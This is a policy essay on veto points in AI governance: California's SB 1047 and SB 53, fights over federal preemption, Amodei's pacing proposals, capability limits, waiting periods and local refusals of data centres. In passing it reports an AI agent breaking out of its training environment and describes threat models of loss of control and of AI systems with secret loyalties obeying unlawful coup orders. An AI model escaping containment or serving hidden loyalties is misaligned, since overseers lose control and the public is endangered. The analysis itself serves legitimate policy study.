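An incomplete agreement can still reduce the danger. If four of the five laboratories agree to publish only when all four consent, and the fifth stays outside, the chance of a harmful release falls from 41% to about 10%. But a laboratory that refuses to join may be the most confident in its own judgement. If it misjudges the danger half the time, the agreement reduces the chance only from 67% to 50%. And if it hurries because the others' restraint leads it to expect to be first, the agreement may not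 reduce the danger at all.

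## Do existing veto points slow advanced AI, or only laws about it?

No American law requires a company to get approval before it trains or releases a more powerful AI model, so companies keep building if Congress cannot agree on a law about AI. A veto on lawmaking keeps the law as it is while the technology changes, which is a fast version of the policy drift that has eroded the minimum wage. A veto on training a model, releasing it or building the data centre that runs it holds back the technology itself until the veto holder agrees.

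Suppose this year's models carry a 1% risk of a serious accident, and the risk doubles with each year's new models. A safety law would halve the risk from every model.

| Situation | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents block the law, and companies need no permission | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| The law passes, and companies need no permission | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| There is no safety law, but new models need permission and a regulator refuses it | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

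By the fourth year, the highest and lowest risks in the table both result from a veto. The regulator's refusal also gives up any benefits the newer models would have brought. Anyone who defends vetoes as caution about AI therefore has to say whether they want to keep the law or the technology unchanged.

### A veto in California

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to prevent AI catastrophes. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols before training, be able to shut a model down, and assess its risks before release, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would also have prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though they could still have trained and evaluated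 one.

The company would have judged the risk of a release itself, without needing an official's approval, subject to outside audits and a possible lawsuit by the state. That is a much weaker restraint than drug approval, but it would have limited development directly.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that the veto helped Google, Meta and OpenAI, which had opposed the bill, and that Anthropic and Elon Musk had cautiously supported it. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he thought a law aimed only at the largest models could create "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

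This is an argument from option value, and Newsom did seek more information by convening a group of experts, which reported in June 2025. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. His veto therefore worked much like a suspensive veto, which delays legislation rather than blocking it.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage risks, protects whistleblowers, and creates a way to report critical safety incidents, according to *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025). It does not prohibit the release of dangerous models. The final law also leaves out the yearly outside audits that the Assembly committee had proposed to start in 2030.

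New evidence does not fully explain the change, because SB 53 also concentrates on the largest developers, which was one of Newsom's objections to SB 1047. He could answer that missing a dangerous small model matters less when a law mainly requires disclosure and nobody mistakes it for full protection. But industry opposition to stricter duties may also have shaped the result. In the year between the two bills, companies released stronger models with neither law in force. Wiener complained after the veto that companies faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers" (Michigan Public, 2024).

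### The fight over state laws

Supporters of lighter regulation have run into veto points too. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. This "moratorium" applied to AI laws, not AI development. The Senate's weaker version would only have kept states that regulated AI from using a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

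Budget bills of this kind are exempt from the filibuster, so the moratorium needed only a simple majority. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it, after Senator Marsha Blackburn abandoned a compromise with Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee (Axios, *Senate strips AI moratorium*, 2025). Cruz then voted to remove his own provision, so the count exaggerates the opposition to it.

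Opposition was still substantial. Some Republican senators valued their own states' AI laws, and most Republican governors had signed a letter against the moratorium, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* reports that the rest of the budget bill passed by 51 votes to 50. One more Republican defection would have defeated the whole bill, so the moratorium's critics were in a strong position.

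The vote helped state legislators and the people who rely on their laws. It also allowed Newsom to sign SB 53 three months later without putting California's share of the fund at risk. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said the vote would let Congress work on a national framework, according to the committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

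In December 2025 supporters tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill, but House Republican leaders left it out, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order instead. Legis1's *AI on Capitol Hill* reports that the order prepared the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, tied federal broadband money to state policy, and directed advisers to draft recommendations for a federal law.

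A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the states' laws remained in force unless a court struck them down. But the threat of a lawsuit or of losing money may discourage a state from passing a new one. Senator Ed Markey and ten colleagues proposed to deny the administration money to carry out the order, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Trump could veto that bill, and overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber. As with the DREAM Act, deadlock in Congress moved the dispute to the president and the courts.

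### The federal bills of 2026

In March 2026 Trump asked Congress for a national framework that would override state AI laws and keep some safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’ Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026). In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years. In return, developers of the most advanced models would have to publish safety reports before release, report accidents to a federal centre, and accept audits by licensed outside organisations. Each violation would cost them $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

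Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that industry, civil society and labour groups all objected to the draft. Industry critics disliked the audits, while a safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

A Senate draft went further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes talks between Cruz, the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would require developers to design the most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the senators were considering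 letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions.

This power to block a release would be a veto on the technology itself, but Congress can create it only by getting a bill past every existing veto point.

The draft stalled before a vote. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. In September the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said companies could regulate themselves, and Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Cantwell opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz said he was frustrated by the lack of bipartisan agreement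 and that his committee could not act until after the November election.

Cruz also stopped two other AI bills himself that week. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, and Cruz objected (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). The next day Cruz blocked a bill by Blackburn that would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). One senator's objection only prevents quick passage by unanimous consent, and Thune could still schedule an ordinary vote. But the Senate was about to leave for the election campaign, so the objection delayed Warner's bill by at least several weeks.

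The deadlock spared AI companies a federal safety law. It also helped the states, because both the House and Senate drafts would have overridden some of their laws.

### What could pass in 2027?

The new Congress may want stricter rules. In October Cantwell published a plan to address catastrophic risks from AI, and a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but they will still need some Republican votes to end a filibuster and many more to override a Trump veto.

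Some Republicans already support safety bills, though sponsoring a bill is easier than voting against a president of one's own party. Senator Josh Hawley wants the Energy Department to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control, and Representative Nathaniel Moran has co-sponsored a bill that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models.

The more likely route is a bill that Trump will sign. In a Cato Institute post, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) argues that the threat of a veto creates an opportunity for light regulation that addresses the main concerns.

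Suppose Democrats would gain 5 from federal safety rules and lose 3 if Congress overrode state laws, while the president would lose 3 from the rules and gain 5 from the override. The president would block the rules alone, and Democrats would block the override alone, but a bill that combined them would leave each side 2 better off. If Democrats insisted on rules that made the president lose 6, he would veto the combined bill because it would leave him 1 worse off.

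By keeping state laws in force, the Senate's 99 to 1 vote therefore also left supporters of regulation with something to trade. If Congress had overridden those laws in 2025, the president would already have what he wanted and would have no reason to accept federal safety rules in exchange. Each new state law may also make companies more eager for a single national standard. But if courts strike down state laws in lawsuits that follow from Trump's order, supporters of regulation will have less to offer.

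### When the status quo is a regulation

In Europe, companies that wanted relief from AI rules needed a new law, because the rules had already been enacted. The European Union's AI Act took effect in stages, and most of its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member governments agreed to simplify the act and postpone these rules until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into products such as medical devices.

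Either the Parliament or the governments could have protected the rules by vetoing the delay, but neither wanted to. The delay helped companies that sell or use high-risk systems, and left people less protected from systems that could wrongly reject them for a job or a loan. It had little effect on the pace of advanced AI, because the act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025.

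The same reasoning applies to SB 53. Now that it is law, its opponents need California's legislature, Congress or a court to remove it, and its supporters can benefit from the veto points that once hindered them.

### Towns that refuse data centres

Local governments have a veto that affects AI development directly. Companies train and run advanced models in data centres, which often need a change in land-use rules or a connection to public water. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a proposed data centre called Project Blue, after residents objected to its demand for water and electricity. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, found that opponents blocked $18 billion worth of American projects and delayed another $46 billion worth between May 2024 and March 2025.

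These refusals spare neighbours noise or higher electricity bills. Judging by the sums alone would overstate their effect on AI, because a developer can go elsewhere. Project Blue's developer, for example, changed the cooling system to use less water and continued the project outside the city limits.

A company looking for a site can try another town if one refuses, just as Sah and Stiglitz's inventor can try another bank if one refuses a loan. If each town independently refuses 60% of proposals, a company that applies to five towns has an 8% chance of being refused by all of them. If each refuses 90%, the chance rises to 59%. Local vetoes could therefore slow construction seriously if opposition became widespread, but a few refusals mostly add expense and delay.

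Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a federal moratorium on new data centres, according to the news site PYMNTS. That would prevent companies from building in another town instead, but they could still build abroad or train better models on the computers they already have.

Local vetoes are also a poor way to single out dangerous AI. A council usually knows how much water a data centre will use, but not which models a company will train there. It may therefore block a data centre for hospital records and approve one for a model that could help someone make a weapon.

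### Premature rules, or none?

Defenders can say that veto points stopped sweeping proposals from both sides. Newsom vetoed a strict bill that he thought lacked evidence, and the Senate blocked a proposal to ban state AI laws for ten years without putting federal rules in their place. The later proposals were more careful. California adopted a narrower law, and the 2026 House draft reduced the ban to three years and added audits.

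However, a narrower law is an improvement only if the parts that legislators removed were mistakes. If some models are too dangerous to release, SB 1047's prohibition on releasing them was its most important part. The industry's own warnings in 2026 may also explain the shorter ban on state laws as much as the Senate's vote in 2025 does.

Critics answer that the vetoes left a fast-moving industry ungoverned. They exaggerate, because SB 53 and the European rules for general-purpose models apply to the largest developers, and ordinary criminal and liability laws apply to everyone. But governments in the United States have almost no power to stop a dangerous release. The International AI Safety Report, which the California Assembly committee quotes, warns that early rules based on limited evidence may be useless or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could make it impossible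 to reduce the risk if AI suddenly becomes much more capable.

Newsom's delay is easier to defend than Congress's. He asked experts for a report, received it within a year and signed a law that drew on it. The Senate talks have stalled partly over who should run safety tests and how strong a federal law must be before it overrides state laws. More evidence about AI might narrow these disagreements but won't settle them, because they are also about who should hold power.

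Delay also does more harm as models improve. In the earlier example, going without the safety law adds half a percentage point of risk in the first year and four points in the fourth. A bad law would also do more harm later, because the models it held back would be more useful. Since both errors become more harmful, it becomes more valuable to learn something during a delay and worse to wait without learning anything.

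## Should building more powerful AI require more approvals?

Three proposals for keeping people in control of more powerful AI appeared on 30 November 2026. They came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic; Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI; and Andy Burnham, the British prime minister.

Amodei and Burnham both fear recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Amodei wrote that AI can't yet do this without people but could become "capable of it in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Each new model could then speed up work on the next, so a law that takes years to pass might come several model generations late.

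### Who could stop what

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives an early outline of a law based on five principles. *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) describes what each would require of companies whose models are among the most advanced. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began to train such a model or use it internally. Outside evaluators would work inside the company with access like an employee's, much as supervisors do in banks. The government or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release or even internal training. A company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. Capability thresholds would stop companies from training or deploying a model if its safety and security had not kept up with its abilities.

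Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on "evolving limits" to how far AI may exceed human ability (quoted in Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). A company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit, and the limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

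Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims for the compact. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

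| Proposal | What it could stop | On what evidence | For how long | Kind of veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: risk assessments and embedded evaluators | Nothing directly | Company reports and inside access | – | None |
| Amodei: outside testing | Training or release | Test results | Until the government is satisfied | Absolute |
| Amodei: waiting period | Use of a much stronger model to improve the next | A measured jump in capability | 60 to 90 days | Suspensive |
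| Amodei: capability thresholds | Training or deployment | Safety that lags behind capability | Until safety catches up | Absolute |
| Altman and Brockman: evolving limits | Progress past each limit | Weak safeguards | Until safeguards are sufficient | Absolute, if anyone enforces it |
| Burnham: Manchester Compact | Nothing so far | Disclosure and expert checks | – | None |

Vetoes are marked "absolute" in the table because they have no end date, though they could still end if a company improved its safeguards. The waiting period, by contrast, runs out even if no one has finished checking the model.

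A law would also need to say who can overrule a mistaken refusal. The stalled Senate draft gave that job to the federal courts. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed guards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. It would also have let the government block a model's deployment only over four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. His November outline extends this power to internal training, which matters because a company can use a dangerous model for months without releasing it.

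### How much time does a wait buy?

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version of the waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. Because Anthropic can continue the research with older models, the wait delays progress by less than 14 days per model.

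Suppose a company's current model needs 120 days of research to produce a new one, and each new model does research twice as fast as the last. The table shows when each new model would be ready.

| New model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Day 120 | Day 120 | Day 120 |
| Second | Day 180 | Day 187 | Day 210 |
| Third | Day 210 | Day 224 | Day 270 |
| Fourth | Day 225 | Day 246 | Day 300 |

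The 14-day wait delays each model by seven days, because the old model does half as much work during the wait as the new one would have done. If each new model were only 10% faster than the last, the delay would be little more than a day. The 60-day wait has a larger effect as progress speeds up, and by the fourth model it has doubled the time between models from 15 days to 30.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in a more detailed model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays were this short because research continued with an AI only slightly behind the newest. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would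 not delay superintelligence that long.

Anthropic has also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. This may delay dangerous capabilities by much less than that, because Anthropic has postponed only one model and its rivals keep working. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that does not go far enough.

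A delay can also be judged by how the time is used. Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and it is moving over 100 technical staff, including senior people, from improving capabilities to safety and security. This work could make the next model safer even if it arrives almost as soon as it would have otherwise. But Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether it has done enough. Parekh reports that Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments, so the company could also drop them.

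The strongest criticism comes from people who think the danger calls for a halt. Häggström had earlier compared the race to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85. He supposes that six more generations of models follow once self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait for each would delay progress by at most 84 days in total.

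### What would a limit measure?

Limiting AI capability requires a way to measure it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of a text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss, and lower scores are better. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports OpenAI's scores as "loss", the logarithm of perplexity. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a perplexity of about 2.7) and had fallen to about 0.76 (a perplexity of about 2.1) when models began solving open mathematical problems.

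A limit on perplexity could apply early, which is a practical advantage, because a company can measure perplexity after pretraining and before the later stages that make a model more useful and perhaps more dangerous. But Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that each company tests its models on its own private code, so the scores are not comparable. A company that measured its models' perplexity on its own code would also be judging its own compliance.

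Kaplan's second objection is that perplexity doesn't measure much of what makes a model capable. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. The difference arose after pretraining, when o1 received more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. A veto on one way of building powerful AI can therefore push companies towards another. If companies could not lower perplexity any further, they could put more effort into reinforcement learning instead, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

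Downes goes too far in dismissing the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. A limit that rises when safeguards improve can still hold a company back for years, but only if someone other than the company decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

### People who can refuse, and machines that may not

One argument for giving someone the power to stop a model is that some of the possible harm is irreversible. A company that releases a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies, and people who lose control of an AI system may be unable to regain it. Britain's AI Security Institute has found that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*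 (2026). A company that builds such a system before anyone can show it is safe may be unable to undo the harm.

The other argument is that AI could remove an informal check on power. Someone who seizes power illegally needs soldiers, police and officials to obey, and South Korea's soldiers showed in 2024 how much their reluctance can matter. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could do the work of people who might have refused. They describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally, someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that others trust, or a small group could keep the most powerful AI for itself. Amodei similarly warns that an army of automated drones could carry out unlawful orders that trained people would be more likely to resist.

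Suppose a coup depends on 20 people, each of whom independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If 20 copies of one AI model replace them, and the model has the same 10% chance of refusing, the copies will probably all behave alike. If they do, they act as a single veto holder, and the chance that they all obey is 90%.

Requiring outside approval before an army or a government puts AI in such jobs could restore part of this check. Testers could look for secret loyalties in the systems and find out whether they refuse unlawful orders. Amodei also wants autonomous weapons to respond to court orders and legislation, so that a judge could stop them even if no soldier was there to hesitate.

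But approval would offer little protection if the person planning the coup controlled the approvers. A president could refuse to let companies release a powerful model to the public while his own officials went on using it, which would give him the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. A company could gain similar access by keeping its best model for internal use. A ban that covers only release might therefore make the danger worse. To guard against a coup, several bodies with different loyalties need to know what the strongest models can do.

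Officials can also use a power to block to extract money or favours. If a delay costs a company $50 million a day, an official who can hold up a release for 60 days without giving reasons can demand concessions worth up to $3 billion. He might ask for a model that praises the government or helps it watch its opponents. Published reasons, a deadline and a quick appeal to a court would limit this, though a deadline helps only if the law specifies what happens when it passes. Slow officials will approve dangerous models by default if the company may then go ahead, and will block good ones if it may not.

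### Would a slowdown help rivals, or the companies that ask for it?

If American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, the delay may only change who builds the most powerful AI first. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. The 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock calculate would fit within that lead, but a two-year delay would not.

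The choice therefore depends on how long it will take to make powerful AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he opposes a general pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would protect the American lead with export controls while seeking cooperation with China on safety. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead will last. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. Neither can test his estimate until researchers have tried to control much more capable systems.

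David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, has a different objection to Amodei's plan and calls it regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable because companies have often supported rules that keep competitors out. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first called for slowing it, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

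Whether incumbents would gain depends on the rule. If testing costs $100 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 1% of its revenue on testing, while a challenger with $200 million spends half. Amodei would apply the law only to companies near the frontier, which spares most small firms but imposes the cost just as a challenger is about to catch up. A waiting period that slows everyone equally also preserves the leader's position, but a capability limit stops the leader first and lets others catch up.

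Amodei also asks for less protection than one would expect from a company seeking regulatory capture. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him arguing that states should mostly remain free to pass stricter laws and that obeying a federal law should not shield a company from lawsuits. This is evidence about his motives, but even a well-meant rule can entrench incumbents if they have a large say in writing the tests.

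In September, Sacks said he would rely on product liability lawsuits instead of an approval regime to discipline AI companies, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). Under liability, nobody has to ask for permission and no official can sell it. But liability works badly when the harm could exceed everything a company owns. Suppose a release would earn a company $30 billion and benefit nobody else, but has a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion. If the company is worth $1 trillion, that is the most it can lose, so its expected liability is only $10 billion and it gains by going ahead. Amodei wants both liability and regulation for roughly this reason.

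Approvals would also delay benefits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, each month of delay means more deaths, whether the delay comes from slower AI research or from drug regulation. Drugs typically take seven or eight years to pass through American or European regulators, and Amodei fears that a flood of AI-designed drugs would overwhelm them. He therefore wants more vetoes on the most powerful models and faster approval for the medicines they help create. These positions are consistent because a model that escapes control could harm far more people than a bad drug could.

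### Building the power to act before using it

Winter and Bullock argued in April 2026 for "radical optionality", in which governments avoid restricting AI development early but spend heavily on preparing to regulate it. Governments would hire experts, set up secure testing, gather information from companies, and obtain flexible legal powers for use if the danger became clear. Winter and Bullock expect this to place a negligible burden on AI companies. They think a measure would be worth paying for even if it had a 95% chance of achieving nothing, because so much depends on how AI development turns out.

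Their main argument against early licensing is that governments predict technology badly and find it hard to abandon regulatory systems they have built. In 1992, for instance, Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and personal computers soon made it mostly obsolete. They think the American government's light regulation of the early internet has worked well. But they think waiting for certainty would be a mistake, because recruiting experts and building institutions takes years.

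Better reviewers can also reduce the number of good proposals rejected without letting more bad ones through, which adding approvals cannot do. In the earlier example, two reviewers who both had to approve passed 64% of good proposals and 9% of bad ones. If training and better evidence allowed a single reviewer to pass 90% of good proposals and 9% of bad ones, the government would block the same share of bad proposals but lose only 10% of good ones instead of 36%.

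The strategy's weakness is in deciding when preparation should end. In June Amodei wrote that policies meant to keep options open had been right when the risks were unclear, but that now "the risks are clearly here." Winter and Bullock accept that dangers to public safety could make stronger regulation necessary, so they may differ from him more about timing than about principle. But if the government waited until an emergency to ask Congress for the power to block a model, the request would have to pass every veto point there. The option is most useful if Congress grants the power in advance, with a clear test for when officials may use it and a date on which it expires unless Congress renews it.

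### Who checks, what they learn, and whom the rule binds

A veto on AI development is more likely to help if its reviewers are independent, the delay produces information, and competitors must obey the same rule. Some proposals meet these conditions better than others.

| Proposal | Independent reviewers | Information from the delay | Competitors bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: testing, evaluators and thresholds in law | Yes, if companies cannot choose lenient testers | Yes, from tests and inside access | Companies near the frontier that American law can reach |
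| Amodei: 60- to 90-day wait in law | Only if outsiders study the model meanwhile | Some, but the wait ends even if tests do not | The same companies |
| Anthropic's own delays | Outsiders can assess them, but Anthropic decides | Some, from security and safety work | None |
| Altman and Brockman: evolving limits | Not specified | Yes, if companies improve their monitoring | Only companies that agree |
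| Burnham: Manchester Compact | Yes, if developers must admit the experts | Disclosure, without a delay | Only countries that carry it out |
| Winter and Bullock: preparation | Yes, government experts | Yes, without a delay | Nobody has to slow down |

Embedded evaluators have already produced the kind of evidence a government would need to decide how long a wait should be. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR, a non-profit organisation, assess its models and safety practices. In November METR reported that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Outsiders who saw only released models would have found that hard to measure. But as long as such an arrangement is voluntary, a company can end it when the findings become inconvenient.

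Voluntary limits also put the company that keeps them at a disadvantage. In September, OpenAI paused work on its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of the closed environment where the company was training it. Altman and Brockman wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, describes the same pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone. The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a shared slowdown, but not to start a slowdown now.

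A national law would solve the problem between American companies but not between countries. The G20 includes the United States and China, so the Manchester Compact could reach further, but the group works by consensus and cannot force its members to comply. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish draft standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. To turn those standards into a veto, governments would have to agree on which results should stop a model, let inspectors verify those results in one another's laboratories, and give someone the authority to act on the findings.
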